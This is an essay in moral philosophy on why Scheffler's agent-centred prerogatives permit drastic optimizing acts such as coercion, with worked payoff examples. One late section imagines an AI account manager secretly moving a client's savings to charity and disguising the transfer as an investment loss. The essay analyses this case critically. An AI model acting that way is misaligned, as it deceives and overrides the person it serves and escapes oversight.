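# Why agent-centred prerogatives permit but do not forbid drastic optimizing acts

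## What are agent-centred prerogatives and restrictions?

*Agent-centred prerogatives* and *agent-centred restrictions* are two departures from the view that people must always do what is best overall. A prerogative permits people, within limits, to favour their own interests and projects over the best overall outcome. A restriction, also called a constraint, sometimes forbids an act even though it would have the best overall outcome. Samuel Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, named both devices and explored a theory, which he called a hybrid, that includes the prerogative but not the restrictions. The prerogative removes the duty to do what is best without forbidding people to do it. Someone living under a hybrid theory therefore need not perform the best act but, in Scheffler's words, "would never be prohibited from doing so", even when the act involves coercing or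 harming somebody.

Agent-centred prerogatives and restrictions both modify act-consequentialism. An act-consequentialist first ranks overall states of affairs from best to worst from an impartial standpoint, so the ranking is the same for everyone. The theory then requires everyone, in every case, to perform the optimal act, which is the one that brings about the highest-ranked state of affairs they can. It leaves open what the ranking is based on. Classical utilitarianism, the most familiar version, ranks outcomes by the total satisfaction they contain, while Scheffler prefers a ranking in which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The outcome also includes the act that produces it, so a consequentialist can treat a killing as bad in itself, in addition to the resulting death.

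### Two objections to consequentialism

Critics make two complaints about act-consequentialism: it demands too much, and it permits too much.

Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, observes that consequentialism sets no limit to the sacrifices morality can require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives examples. On this view, spending an evening in front of the television is wrong if you could do more good at the food bank, and spending it at the food bank is wrong if you could do still more good delivering medical aid in Africa. You would also have to give up your life if that would save just two other people.

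The second complaint is about what the theory lets people do to others. If killing one innocent person will save two, a consequentialist must approve of the killing, other things being equal. In *The Right, the All Right, and the Good*, a review of Scheffler's book, Judith Lichtenberg (1983) uses the stock case of a small-town sheriff who can prevent a riot that will kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent person whom the mob wants dead. Many people think he must not do it.

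Opponents of consequentialism often say that some actions are right even though they do not maximize the good. Lichtenberg points out that this is ambiguous. It can mean that morality sometimes forbids the best act, or only that morality does not always require it. The second claim does not imply the first, and the first implies the second only for the forbidden acts, since a theory can forbid some optimal acts and still require the best act on every other occasion.

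Suppose a theory answers the complaint about demands by permitting a passer-by to stay on the bank when she could save two drowning strangers only by giving up her own life. This permission protects her from having to sacrifice herself, but it does not limit what the sheriff may do to his prisoner. At most, it would excuse the sheriff from framing the prisoner if doing so meant a great sacrifice for the sheriff himself. If he would sacrifice little, the theory would require him to frame the prisoner.

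W. D. Ross's theory, a standard alternative to consequentialism, is the reverse case, since it answers the complaint about permitting too much but does little to answer the complaint about demands. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, which do not reduce to the duty to produce good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. Ross thought that the agent should keep the promise and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. He treated the duty not to harm others in the same way, so he can object to what the sheriff does. But he added that where no special obligation applies, "we ought to do what will produce most good". A person with a free evening and no promises to keep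 must therefore still go to the food bank, if that would produce the most good.

David Sobel disputes that the two objections are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the demandingness objection counts the death a duty would make you bring on yourself but not the deaths you would merely allow, so it relies on the distinction between causing and allowing harm, as do many versions of the other objection. The encyclopedia's reply is that a duty can be demanding even when it only requires you to allow a loss. If you can survive only by killing an innocent person, the duty not to kill requires you to let yourself die, which is clearly a heavy demand. On this view, a loss is relevant because it falls on the person who has the duty. This reply seems correct, and in any case Ross's theory faces one objection without the other.

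### The integrity objection

Scheffler took up the complaint about demands in the form Bernard Williams gave it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams describes George, a chemist with a family to support and poor job prospects, who objects to chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory researching such weapons. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. According to utilitarianism, George should take the job.

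Williams objected more to how the utilitarian reaches the answer than to the answer itself. The utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and it is outweighed because of what another chemist happens to want. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside a commitment on which he has built his life whenever other people's projects tip the sum against it. He called the expectation "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". Integrity here means something like wholeness, a fit between what a person cares about and what he does.

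Scheffler found it unclear which feature of utilitarianism the objection targets, and he concluded that it is the way the theory makes people treat their own commitments. People acquire commitments, and care about them, out of all proportion to the value those commitments have in an impartial ranking of outcomes, yet consequentialism requires them to give time and energy to those commitments in *strict proportion* to that value. Scheffler rejected another natural reading, that the trouble is that George's projects become dispensable if the world gets bad enough, because nearly every moral theory short of complete egoism has that implication. On his reading, the objection applies to every form of act-consequentialism, however it ranks outcomes, and whether another person's plans or a natural disaster makes giving up a commitment the best option.

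If the problem is the requirement of strict proportion, the theory should replace it with an agent-centred prerogative, which allows people to give their own projects more than their impartial share of attention.

But the recasting leaves out George's belief, noted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that taking the job would be wrong for him or for anyone, not just that he is free to turn it down. His case therefore raises both complaints, and a prerogative can meet only one of them, because it permits him to accept the job as well as to refuse it.

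### Prerogative, restriction, option

Under Scheffler's version of the agent-centred prerogative, each agent may give her own interests up to M times as much weight as anyone else's, for some number M.

Consequentialists can also justify looking after oneself. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that each person knows his own needs best and has the most opportunity to meet them, so some self-concern produces the most good. This argument permits self-concern only when no other act would do more good, whereas a prerogative still applies when everyone agrees that the agent could do more good elsewhere.

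The other is a protected zone. For example, people might owe the world their best efforts half of the time and be free to do anything in the other half. Scheffler rejects this arrangement because it would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist would be free to torture people. He instead limits a prerogative by comparing the agent's sacrifice with the good at stake.

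Scheffler defines an agent-centred restriction as a rule that it is at least sometimes wrong to break even when one breach would prevent several equally serious breaches of the same rule, or something else just as bad, and the options do not otherwise differ in any morally important way. The definition uses such cases because a consequentialist can also condemn nearly all murders, by ranking each one as a terrible thing, and disagrees with a defender of restrictions only where one murder would prevent several. Scheffler's model case has six agents. Unless the first harms an undeserving person, the other five will each inflict the same harm on five other people, equally undeserving, and no other option is available. Anyone who holds that the first agent must refrain, in at least some cases of this kind, accepts a restriction.

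Changing how outcomes are ranked cannot replace a restriction. Even if the best outcome is defined as the one in which the fewest people suffer serious harm, a restriction will sometimes forbid an agent to bring it about. Restrictions also differ in strength. Absolutists think it is wrong to violate a restriction even to save the world. Others think a restriction no longer applies when the amount of good at stake is above some threshold, so one violation might be acceptable to prevent twenty others but not to prevent three. Scheffler himself doubted that restrictions have a good justification.

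A moral option is a choice in which doing an act and not doing it are both permissible. Prerogatives create options by permitting the agent to do either the best act or something less good. Restrictions remove options by forbidding the acts they cover. Options can also have other sources. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) points out that even a theory which always requires the best leaves a choice when several acts tie for first place, and a coarse enough ranking would produce many such ties. Ties, however, leave no room for supererogatory acts, which are morally better than what is required but not themselves required. To make room for them, a theory has to permit both a better act and a worse one, which a prerogative allows it to do. Under a hybrid theory, the passer-by who gives her life for the two strangers does something supererogatory.

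Since a theory may include or omit each of the two devices, there are four possible combinations.

| Theory | Prerogative | Restrictions | May one always do the optimal act? | When may one do less than the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | No | No | Yes | Never |
| Hybrid theory | Yes | No | Yes | When the best would cost the agent too much |
| Ordinary deontology | Yes | Yes | No | When the best would cost the agent too much, or a restriction forbids it |
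| Restrictions only | No | Yes | No | Only when a restriction forbids the best |

Lichtenberg sorts the first three theories by asking whether one must always maximize the good and whether one may always do so. The consequentialist answers yes to both, the deontologist no to both, and Scheffler no to the first and yes to the second. These questions don't separate the theories in the last two rows of the table, because any rule that forbids the best act also releases people from a duty to perform it. When no restriction applies, ordinary deontology still leaves people some room for their own lives, but the theory in the last row leaves none. Scheffler mentions that theory only in a footnote, as something one can imagine, though Ross's view is close to a real example.

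Scheffler wrote that he knew of no earlier discussion of the hybrid position. It appeals to anyone who thinks consequentialism is too demanding but finds it odd to forbid an act that would make things go best. Its drawback appears in the fourth column, where the hybrid theory has the same entry as act-consequentialism.

### Drastic acts and optimal acts

How serious that drawback is depends on what optimal acts are like. Most of those mentioned so far, such as an evening at the food bank or a large donation, are harmless. The worrying cases are drastic acts, meaning coercive, harmful or hard-to-reverse interventions in other people's affairs. Whether an act is drastic depends on what it does to people, not on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives, so a drastic act can be far from optimal. Many are, and Scheffler relies on this when he considers the use of force. Even if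 it would be best overall for a man to abandon his projects and do something more useful, it may not be best for somebody else to force him to, because force has bad effects of its own, which are usually considerable.

Some acts are both drastic and optimizing. In Williams's other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one of them himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, all twenty will die. Killing a captive is an extremely drastic act, but here it has the better outcome. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but not obviously so.

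The sheriff is harder to classify. A consequentialist can reply that framing the innocent is not optimal because it undermines the courts, on which everyone's welfare depends. Philosophers then add, as Lichtenberg notes, that nobody will ever find out, or that the sheriff will die of a heart attack five minutes later. These additions are artificial, but they matter because a hybrid theory guarantees permission for a drastic act only if that act is optimal. Scheffler speaks of the best actual outcome for simplicity, but acknowledges that most consequentialists use expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. On the simpler formulation, a sheriff who wrongly believes that the framing will stop the riot cannot appeal to the guarantee. If expected value is the standard, he may be able to, provided that the odds were good enough when he acted.

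## Why is the best act always permitted under a prerogative?

A prerogative releases people from the duty to perform the optimal act, which is different from forbidding them to perform it. The notation of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission, makes the difference easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) writes OB p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not", and defines the other statuses from these. If p means that someone performs a certain act, the main statuses are defined as follows.

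| Status | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | OB p | She must do it |
| Forbidden | OB ¬p | She must not do it |
| Not required | ¬OB p | She need not do it |
| Permissible | ¬OB ¬p | She may do it |
| Optional | ¬OB p and ¬OB ¬p | She may do it or not, as she likes |

An act is forbidden when we are required not to do it, which is different from not being required to do it. Someone who borrows a friend's car must return it on time. She doesn't have to buy the friend dinner as well, but she isn't forbidden to.

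The usual interpretation of the notation lets us prove this. An act is required if the agent performs it in every acceptable course of events, and forbidden if she performs it in none of them. Suppose there are two acceptable courses of events, one with the dinner and one without. Then the dinner is neither required nor forbidden, so "not required" does not entail "forbidden". "Forbidden" does entail "not required", provided that obligations never conflict.

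Under a prerogative, the optimal act is sometimes not required. It does not logically follow that people may perform it. In ordinary deontology, for example, the sheriff has no duty to frame his prisoner and is also forbidden to do so. In a hybrid theory, the content of Scheffler's rule guarantees that the optimal act is permitted.

### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler gave the rule in his book and restated it, using the multiplier M, in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an essay included in the revised edition. An agent may perform an act P unless some alternative A meets both of these conditions:

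- *The ranking condition:* A has a better overall outcome than P when everyone's interests count equally.
- *The cost condition:* the total net loss to others if the agent does P rather than A is more than M times the net loss to the agent if she does A rather than P.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of benefits. Write a(X) for what the agent gets if she performs act X, and o(X) for what everyone else gets in total. Then A rules out P if and only if

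a(A) + o(A) > a(P) + o(P)  and  o(A) − o(P) > M × [a(P) − a(A)].

The optimal act is always permitted because an alternative can rule out an act only if the alternative's overall outcome is better, and no alternative has a better overall outcome than the optimal act. This ranking condition does not include M, so the result holds for any value of M. The result also does not depend on ranking outcomes by adding up benefits. If the ranking gives extra weight to the worst off, as Scheffler prefers, a different act may rank highest, but the rule will permit that act too.

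Raising M can add permissions but never removes any. M appears only in the cost condition, where it multiplies what the agent would lose by doing A. If a better alternative would cost her something, a higher M makes it harder for that alternative to rule out the act she prefers. If it would cost her nothing, it rules out her preferred act at every M, because any multiple of zero is zero. The same is true if the better alternative would also be better for her. At M = 1, where the agent's interests count the same as anyone else's, the two conditions coincide and only optimal acts are permitted, as in act-consequentialism. As M rises, agents gain permission to do acts that produce less and less good, and they are still permitted to do the optimal act.

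M multiplies the agent's loss, not her level of well-being. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, explains this with two agents. Doing what is best would lower the first agent's well-being from 100 to 50 and the second's from 200 to 190. If M multiplied their levels of well-being, the second agent would have more freedom to refuse than the first, although she would lose only a fifth as much.

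Scheffler calls the suggestion of mathematical precision "wholly artificial". Nobody knows what M is, and most benefits don't come in units. The proof still holds, because it requires only that some outcomes are better than others.

### A doctor and an outbreak

Suppose an infectious disease has reached a remote town. A doctor can do nothing, spend her evenings persuading infected families to stay home, or lock them in. Persuading them would take much of her time, and locking them in would take even more and lose her most of her friends. The payoffs are invented.

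| Act | Doctor | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Persuade | 4 | 130 | 134 |
| Coerce | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The 180 is a net figure. Coercing leaves the families 40 worse off than persuading would, and the rest of the town 90 better off.

Applying the rule means comparing each act with every act that has a better total. The better act no longer rules out the worse one once M reaches what others would lose divided by what the doctor would save.

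| What she does | Better alternative | Loss to others | Saving to the doctor | Lowest M that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Persuade | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Stay out | Coerce | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Persuade | Coerce | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |

To be permitted, an act must pass a comparison with each alternative. At M = 5, staying out passes against persuading but fails against coercing, and persuading also fails a comparison. Only coercing is permitted, so the doctor must lock the families in. At M = 10, she may stay out or coerce, but not persuade. At M = 13, she may do any of the three.

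Coercing does not appear in the left-hand column because no alternative is better, so no value of M forbids it. Raising M doesn't protect the families, because it gives extra weight only to the doctor's interests. Their loss has the same ordinary weight it would have if the disease had caused it. Persuading would become the best act only if that loss rose from 40 to more than 86.

Dropping the ranking condition and keeping only the cost condition would prohibit coercing. The doctor would then have to choose the act with the largest total after multiplying her own benefits by M. At M = 10 the totals are 200 for staying out, 170 for persuading and 180 for coercing, so she would have to stay out. But this rule would forbid her to coerce the families because coercing is bad for her, not because it is bad for them. For the same reason, it would forbid her to give up her evenings to persuade them,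 and it would forbid a passer-by to give up her own life to save two strangers.

Kagan finds a problem of this kind in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of why people may favour their own interests. Nagel held that an agent's personal reasons often outweigh impartial ones. If they do, Kagan replies, it is mysterious how the agent could be permitted to make the sacrifice, since she would be acting against the stronger reasons. He thinks that anyone defending the ordinary view has to explain why a sacrifice that morality does not require is permissible, and even admirable. Scheffler's ranking condition permits the sacrifice because it never lets a worse outcome rule out a better one. It permits the doctor to lock people in and the passer-by to drown for strangers for the same reason, which is that the agent makes a sacrifice and the outcome is the best available.

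### Why may she coerce but not persuade?

At M = 10, persuading is the only one of the three acts that the rule forbids. This looks wrong, because persuading has a better outcome than staying out and is much gentler than coercing.

If the doctor stays out, she saves herself 10 and the others lose 80, which is within the limit of 100. If she persuades rather than coerces, she saves herself only 4 and the others lose 50, which is over the limit of 40. Persuading already requires most of the sacrifice that the best act does, and by giving up a little more she could do much more good. Staying out is permissible because it spares her a larger sacrifice, not because it is better than persuading.

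Which acts the rule permits depends on how the agent's sacrifice grows relative to the good it does. Mulgan describes an agent who can give all her money to charity, most of it or none of it, and for whom giving becomes more painful as she gives more. The outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 50, and her sacrifices are 10, 1 and 0. With M at 6, she need not give everything, because going from most to all would add only 1 in value for a further sacrifice of 9. But she may not keep all her money, because giving most of it would add 49 for a sacrifice of only 1. Mulgan uses the case to show why the rule should compare an act with every better alternative. If the rule compared giving nothing only with giving everything, the difference in value would be 50 against a sacrifice of 10, and she would be allowed to give nothing. In the doctor's case, the sacrifice does more good as it goes on. Her first 6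 units produce 30 for the others and her last 4 produce 50, so as M rises, the rule permits her to do nothing or everything before it permits her to stop in the middle.

Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem" is a purer case of the same kind. Pummer (2019) describes it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are in deadly danger, and you can do nothing, lose both your arms to save one child, or lose both your arms to save both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large, and wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Horton observes that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to do the first rather than the second. That would mean you ought to save neither child rather than save one, which is hard to believe. On Scheffler's rule, no value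 of M would permit saving only one, because the extra sacrifice needed to save both is zero.

Horton's own solution makes the duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can no longer cite that loss as a reason for not saving both. As Pummer points out, this means that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others does more than duty requires, because being willing to make the sacrifice removes their permission not to make it. The solution also requires less of people who are unwilling to help. If it were extended to the outbreak, any doctor willing to make the full sacrifice of 10 would have a duty to coerce.

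Pummer instead denies that when one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one if you are not going to do what is best. Suppose that pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and keeps a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may press neither, and it would be wrong to press the first, since the second does more good and is no worse for you. But it would be absurd to say that if you won't press the second button, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that there are *conditional permissions*. If you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best, even though it is wrong when all your options are taken into account.

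This fits Scheffler's rule well. If the doctor is not going to lock the families in, we can set that option aside and apply the rule to the other two. Persuading then has the better outcome, so the rule permits it, and at M = 10 it still permits staying out.

A conditional permission removes the absurd advice to stay at home rather than persuade, but it does not make persuading unconditionally permissible. A higher M would make it so here, but for any M there are possible cases where imprisoning does so much more good than persuading, relative to the agent's extra sacrifice, that persuading is again impermissible. Many people would also say that a doctor who stops at persuasion because she does not want to imprison her neighbours has done nothing wrong. Scheffler's rule can take account of her reluctance only by counting how much she would suffer if she overcame it.

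In a footnote, Scheffler mentions a different prerogative that would close the gap. It uses the extra weight on the agent's interests to set a benchmark, and permits only outcomes that rank at least as high as that benchmark in the impartial ranking. Whatever the benchmark, this version could not permit the doctor to stay out but forbid her to persuade, because persuading ranks higher than staying out. Scheffler thought it more demanding and less plausible than his own version. It would still permit coercing, which has the best outcome and so ranks at least as high as any benchmark.

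### An agent whose project is the general good

Scheffler noticed that his hybrid theory always permits the best act, and he thought this was the right result. He describes two kinds of people who might use this permission. One willingly sacrifices her own projects for the greater good, which is supererogatory. The other has no conflicting project, because bringing about the best state of affairs is her project.

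Scheffler's argument goes back to the integrity objection. Permitting people to keep to their own commitments is enough to answer it. Someone who acts on a desire to bring about the best outcome is not alienated from her actions, since they express what she cares about most. Scheffler concludes that there is "no reason from the standpoint of personal integrity to forbid that". A doctor who has devoted her life to the town's health and locks the families in to protect it has as much integrity, in this sense, as a doctor who stays at home to paint. If anything, a prohibition would stop the first doctor from acting on her convictions.

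The argument seems right about integrity, but it shows only that one reason for having a prerogative is not also a reason for having a restriction. It leaves open whether there are other reasons for a restriction, such as a claim the families have against being locked in.

Scheffler does not think that morality must make room for every project that someone holds with integrity. He mentions a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners, and a mercenary who kills for the highest bidder out of a love of adventure. He isn't sure whether to say that such people lack integrity or that integrity is not enough, but either way he thinks a prerogative should not protect whatever they do. The cost condition limits what they may do, but only when there is a better alternative, so it never limits someone who always does what is best. Motives also make no difference under the rule. If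 killing a certain person were the best thing the mercenary could do, he would be permitted to do it, just as a reluctant philanthropist would be.

Promises do not change the result either. Scheffler suggests that a person who makes a promise might ordinarily give up the right to put her own interests ahead of the interests of the person she promised. A hybrid theory could then forbid her to break the promise merely for her own convenience. But it would still let her break it whenever doing so made the overall outcome better, even by as little as the single unit in Ross's example.

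Devotion to the general good can also reduce an agent's freedom to refrain. If the success of people's projects is part of their interests, a doctor who cares above all about the town's health may lose much less by coercing. Suppose coercing leaves her with 8 instead of 0. Staying out would then leave her only 2 better off and the others 80 worse off, so the rule would permit it only if M were at least 40. An agent who would lose nothing by coercing would have to coerce at any M.

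### Optimal acts and high-impact acts

The guarantee covers only the optimal act, and an act can do a great deal of good without being optimal. Suppose the doctor could also have armed men confine the whole town, with payoffs of 0 for her and 150 for everyone else. This would have a better outcome than persuading or staying out. But locking in only the infected families would give the others 30 more and leave her no worse off, so the rule forbids confining the whole town whatever M is. To fall under the guarantee, an intervention must do at least as well as every other available act, including gentler ones the agent may not have thought of, and not just better than leaving people alone.

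An act can therefore lose its guarantee of being permitted when a new option becomes available. Suppose the doctor finds she could pay for nurses to visit every infected household, with payoffs of −2 for her and 190 for the others. Paying for nurses is now the optimal act, with a total of 188, and locking the families in is second best.

An act that loses the guarantee may still be permissible. Compared with paying for nurses, coercing leaves the others 10 worse off and the doctor 2 better off. The rule forbids her to coerce at M = 4, but at M = 10 it permits her to lock the families in to spare herself the extra expense. Kagan has this kind of permission in mind when he objects that a prerogative allows people to harm others for their own benefit. A drastic act is thus permissible at every value of M if it is optimal, but otherwise only if M is high enough that the better alternatives would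 demand too much of the agent.

There is no limit on how drastic an optimal act may be. In the original example, the families lose 40 and the rest of the town gains 90. If the families lost 4,000 and the rest of the town gained 4,050, the net gain would still be 50 and the verdicts would be the same. A ranking that gave extra weight to the worst off might put coercing lower in that case, and a consequentialist could make the same correction. But whichever ranking is used, the act at the top is always permitted, however severely it harms some people.

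### When the agent misjudges what is best

So far the doctor has known exactly what each act would lead to. When she has to guess, as the sheriff does, the verdict can depend on whether the rule uses actual outcomes or expected value.

Suppose locking the families in might not work. If it works, the others get 180 as before. If it fails, the families escape and spread the disease, and the others get only 60. With a 70 per cent chance of success, the expected value for the others is 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 60 = 144. Coercing then has a higher expected total than persuading, which has 134, so a rule based on expected value permits it whatever M is. Even if the families do escape, the doctor was still permitted to lock them in. A rule based on actual outcomes would not have permitted it, because persuading would have been better both for her and for everybody else.

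Coercing has the best expected outcome only if its chance of success is above about 62 per cent. Below that, persuading has a higher expected total and requires a smaller sacrifice from the doctor, so the rule forbids coercing at every M. An error about the odds can therefore lead the doctor to think that coercing is always permitted when it is always forbidden. A mistake about the size of a benefit need not have this effect. Mulgan imagines a donor who has heard that a charity might have become ten times more effective or ten times less, and does not know whether to believe it. She cannot tell how much she is required to give. But whether the charity's effectiveness has risen, fallen or stayed the same, it does more good with her money than she could, so she can be sure that giving more than required is permissible. The doctor cannot be sure that coercing is permissible, because she does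 not know which act is best.

It also matters whose probabilities count. Suppose the doctor is 90 per cent sure that locking the families in will work, but the objective chance is only 50 per cent. The expected payoff to the others is 168 on her own estimate, which gives her the guarantee, but 120 on the objective probability, which does not. If an agent's own beliefs set the standard, anyone who sincerely thought she was doing what was best would have the guarantee, however careless her reasoning. Using the probabilities that her evidence supports would deny the guarantee to careless agents without condemning careful ones for facts they could not have known. One can also say, in line with a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that an agent who could not have known that her act was objectively wrong did wrong but is not to blame. That judgement would concern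 the doctor's blameworthiness and would not make her act permissible.

In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar considers two ways to work out what someone may do with imperfect information. She could start from the verdicts that would apply if she knew all the facts, and try to comply with them as well as her uncertainty allows. Or she could start from the moral reasons behind those verdicts, and weigh them by their probability.

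The two approaches can differ on what the doctor may do. At M = 10, staying out is permissible whether or not locking the families in would work, while coercing is permissible only if it would. If she ought to minimize her chance of acting wrongly, she must stay out, even when coercing has a 70 per cent chance of success and the best expected outcome. If she ought to weigh the reasons, and they add up as expected value does, she may coerce.

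Minimizing the chance of wrongdoing would thus forbid some drastic acts with the best expected outcome, without any restriction on coercion. But it would also forbid many acts that nobody wants to forbid. Suppose that a passer-by could give her life for a 90 per cent chance of saving two drowning strangers. If the attempt fails, Scheffler's rule, applied to actual outcomes, counts it as wrong, because staying on the bank would have been better for her and no worse for them. At M = 10, staying on the bank is certain not to be wrong, so minimizing the chance of wrongdoing would forbid the attempt. A hybrid theorist who wants to permit risky rescues has good reason to use expected value instead, and must then accept that the guarantee will cover some acts of coercion that turn out badly.

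## May someone be forced to make a sacrifice they are free to refuse?

A prerogative gives extra weight to a person's interests only in her own decisions. When someone else decides what to do to her, her interests count the same as everyone's. A hybrid theory can therefore permit one person to refuse a sacrifice and permit a second person to force it on her. Scheffler accepted this consequence and added that governments might have a duty to use such force.

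### Sophie and her accountant

Boran (2005), in *Sur la portée des prérogatives personnelles*, imagines a music student, Sophie, who hopes to become a cellist but could give much of what she owns to fight poverty. Suppose that giving away her savings would make Sophie worse off by 10 and others better off by 60. Giving is then optimal, since it would raise the total by 50. But if M is 10, she may keep the money, because the 60 that others would lose is less than ten times the 10 she would lose by giving.

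Suppose Sophie's accountant could transfer the savings to a charity without asking her. His prerogative gives extra weight to his own interests but not to hers, so her loss counts as only 10 in his decision. If the transfer had no other bad effects and he had no better option, it would be his optimal act and he would be free to make it. If it required no sacrifice from him, he would even have to make it, whatever the value of M.

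Write s for what the sacrifice would cost Sophie, g for what others would gain from it, and c for the further costs of forcing it on her. She may refuse when g is no more than M × s. Forcing her has a better outcome than leaving her alone when g is more than s + c. Both are true when

s + c < g ≤ M × s.

At M = 1 no sacrifice falls in this range, because Sophie would have to make every optimal sacrifice herself. The range widens as M rises. A more generous prerogative lets her refuse sacrifices that would do others more good, and those are the ones other people have most reason to force on her.

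Sophie may also defend herself. If she could block the transfer by changing her password, the theory would permit it, because the effects would be the same as if she had refused to give. Neither she nor the accountant does anything wrong if he tries to take the money and she tries to stop him. She is permitted to keep her savings, but she has no claim against him that he leave them alone.

One might try to protect Sophie by permitting other people to respect her prerogative. *What We Owe to Ourselves* quotes a puzzle about this from the philosopher John Taurek. B can keep his arm only if C dies. Taurek supposes that B may choose to keep it, and asks why a third party may not make the same choice. A theory could permit third parties to do so by letting them give B's interests the same extra weight that B does. The accountant may then leave Sophie's savings alone, even if the transfer would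 require no sacrifice from him. But he may still take them, because the extra weight only adds permissions and leaves the optimal act permissible.

### Scheffler's two replies

Scheffler considers this consequence as an objection to his own theory. The prerogative was supposed to free people from having to pursue their projects in strict proportion to the projects' impartial value. If others may force them to do what is best, they seem to lose that freedom.

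Governments pose the greatest threat. Scheffler leaves open what principles a hybrid theory should apply to them, but describes three possibilities. A government might have no prerogative, since it is not a person with a life of its own, so it might have to do whatever is best. It might have a prerogative to favour its own citizens to some extent. Or citizens might use their own prerogatives to set up a government that serves their legitimate ends. On the first view, a government would apparently have to take Sophie's savings and treat everyone else the same way, so individuals' prerogatives would have no practical effect.

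Scheffler replies that force has bad effects, so even a government with a duty to do what is best would not have to force everyone all the time. Suppose the transfer would leave Sophie frightened and angry, a loss of 10. The police investigation would add a loss of 15, and the accountant's other clients would lose 30 by moving their money to places where it does less good. Then c is 55, the transfer lowers the total by 5, and the theory forbids it at every M, provided the accountant gains nothing from it.

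This reply shows that force will often not be optimal, but in plenty of cases it still will be. Taxation is probably one of them. A predictable tax frightens people much less than a raid on their savings, and a government can collect it without making anyone distrust their accountant. Many people think that the state may tax Sophie to relieve poverty even though she has no duty to give the same amount herself. So the idea that someone may be forced to make a sacrifice she is free to refuse is less strange than it first sounds. But it is hard to accept that the accountant may take her money on his own initiative whenever doing so would be optimal.

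Scheffler also replies that the integrity objection concerns what a theory directly requires of people. A hybrid theory never requires Sophie to treat her music as worth no more than its impartial value. If the accountant takes her savings, he might end her career, and Scheffler grants that such harm can violate the victim's integrity or do something even worse. But this is a complaint that the theory permits too much. Kagan warns that critics often fail to separate that complaint from the complaint that a theory demands too much.

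The reply seems right about the integrity objection as Scheffler understands it. Losing her savings does not make Sophie act against her convictions, any more than losing them in a fire would. The reply is less clearly right if the accountant threatens to ruin her unless she spends her evenings working for the charity. She would then spend much of her life on activities that have nothing to do with what she cares about, which is close to what Williams complained of. Scheffler can answer that this is the result of the threat rather than the moral theory. But the theory requires her to admit that the accountant did nothing wrong, which is a lot to ask of someone whose plans he has just destroyed.

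### What if force were cheap, quiet and accurate?

In the example, Sophie is protected by c, which depends on facts about accountants, police and clients. Suppose that an AI system manages her account instead. It can make the transfer look like an investment loss, so Sophie is disappointed but not frightened, nobody investigates, and the other clients never hear of it. If c falls from 55 to 2, the transfer raises the total by 48. The theory then permits the transfer if the system has no better option, even though Sophie's music matters to her as much as before.

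Some of the cost might remain because the ranking of outcomes can count coercion and deception as bad in themselves. If it counted the secret transfer as a loss of 20, the transfer would still raise the total by 28. A penalty of 50 would protect Sophie here, but not if the charity could do twice as much good with the money. Whatever finite penalty a defender of the hybrid theory chooses, some benefit will outweigh it.

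A system this capable would also have gentler options, such as looking for willing donors. This could protect Sophie if the system has to choose between asking for donations and taking her savings. If it can do both, doing both may be best. Willing donors would make her money unnecessary only if they gave so much that another 10 from her would do little good, and donations to relieve world poverty are a long way from that point.

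A secret transfer also avoids the harm of setting a precedent. In "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", Scheffler discusses people who harm others for their own gain and observes that a general practice of such harm would be catastrophic, but no single act has all those consequences. Likewise, people would stop saving if forced transfers put everyone's savings at risk, but one undiscovered theft has no such effect. Scheffler suggests that a hybrid theory might assess rules instead of single acts, and he leaves open whether it should. If it did, it might forbid the transfer because of what would happen if such transfers were common.

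For an AI system, the practice may matter even if the theory assesses acts one by one. Suppose a company installs the same system in a million accounts. The company's decision to let it make secret transfers is a single act, and it has all the consequences of the practice. The transfers also become much harder to keep secret. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of coming to light, we should expect about ten discoveries in a million transfers. After the first, everyone with such an account would have reason to worry. This is a serious objection, but it applies more to the company's policy than to a single transfer by a single system.

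John Rawls held that we should compare moral principles by imagining that everyone publicly accepts them. This publicity condition bears on secret force more generally. If Sophie knew that her account manager accepted a principle permitting secret transfers, she would have to worry about her savings even if nobody ever touched them, and under Rawls's condition this worry would count against the principle. Scheffler discusses the condition at length but does not insist on it, because he wants his case for a prerogative to hold even if a moral theory may require people to be ignorant of its principles. A hybrid theorist who wanted to use publicity against secret coercion would therefore have to add the condition to the theory and argue for it.

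### Why errors still matter

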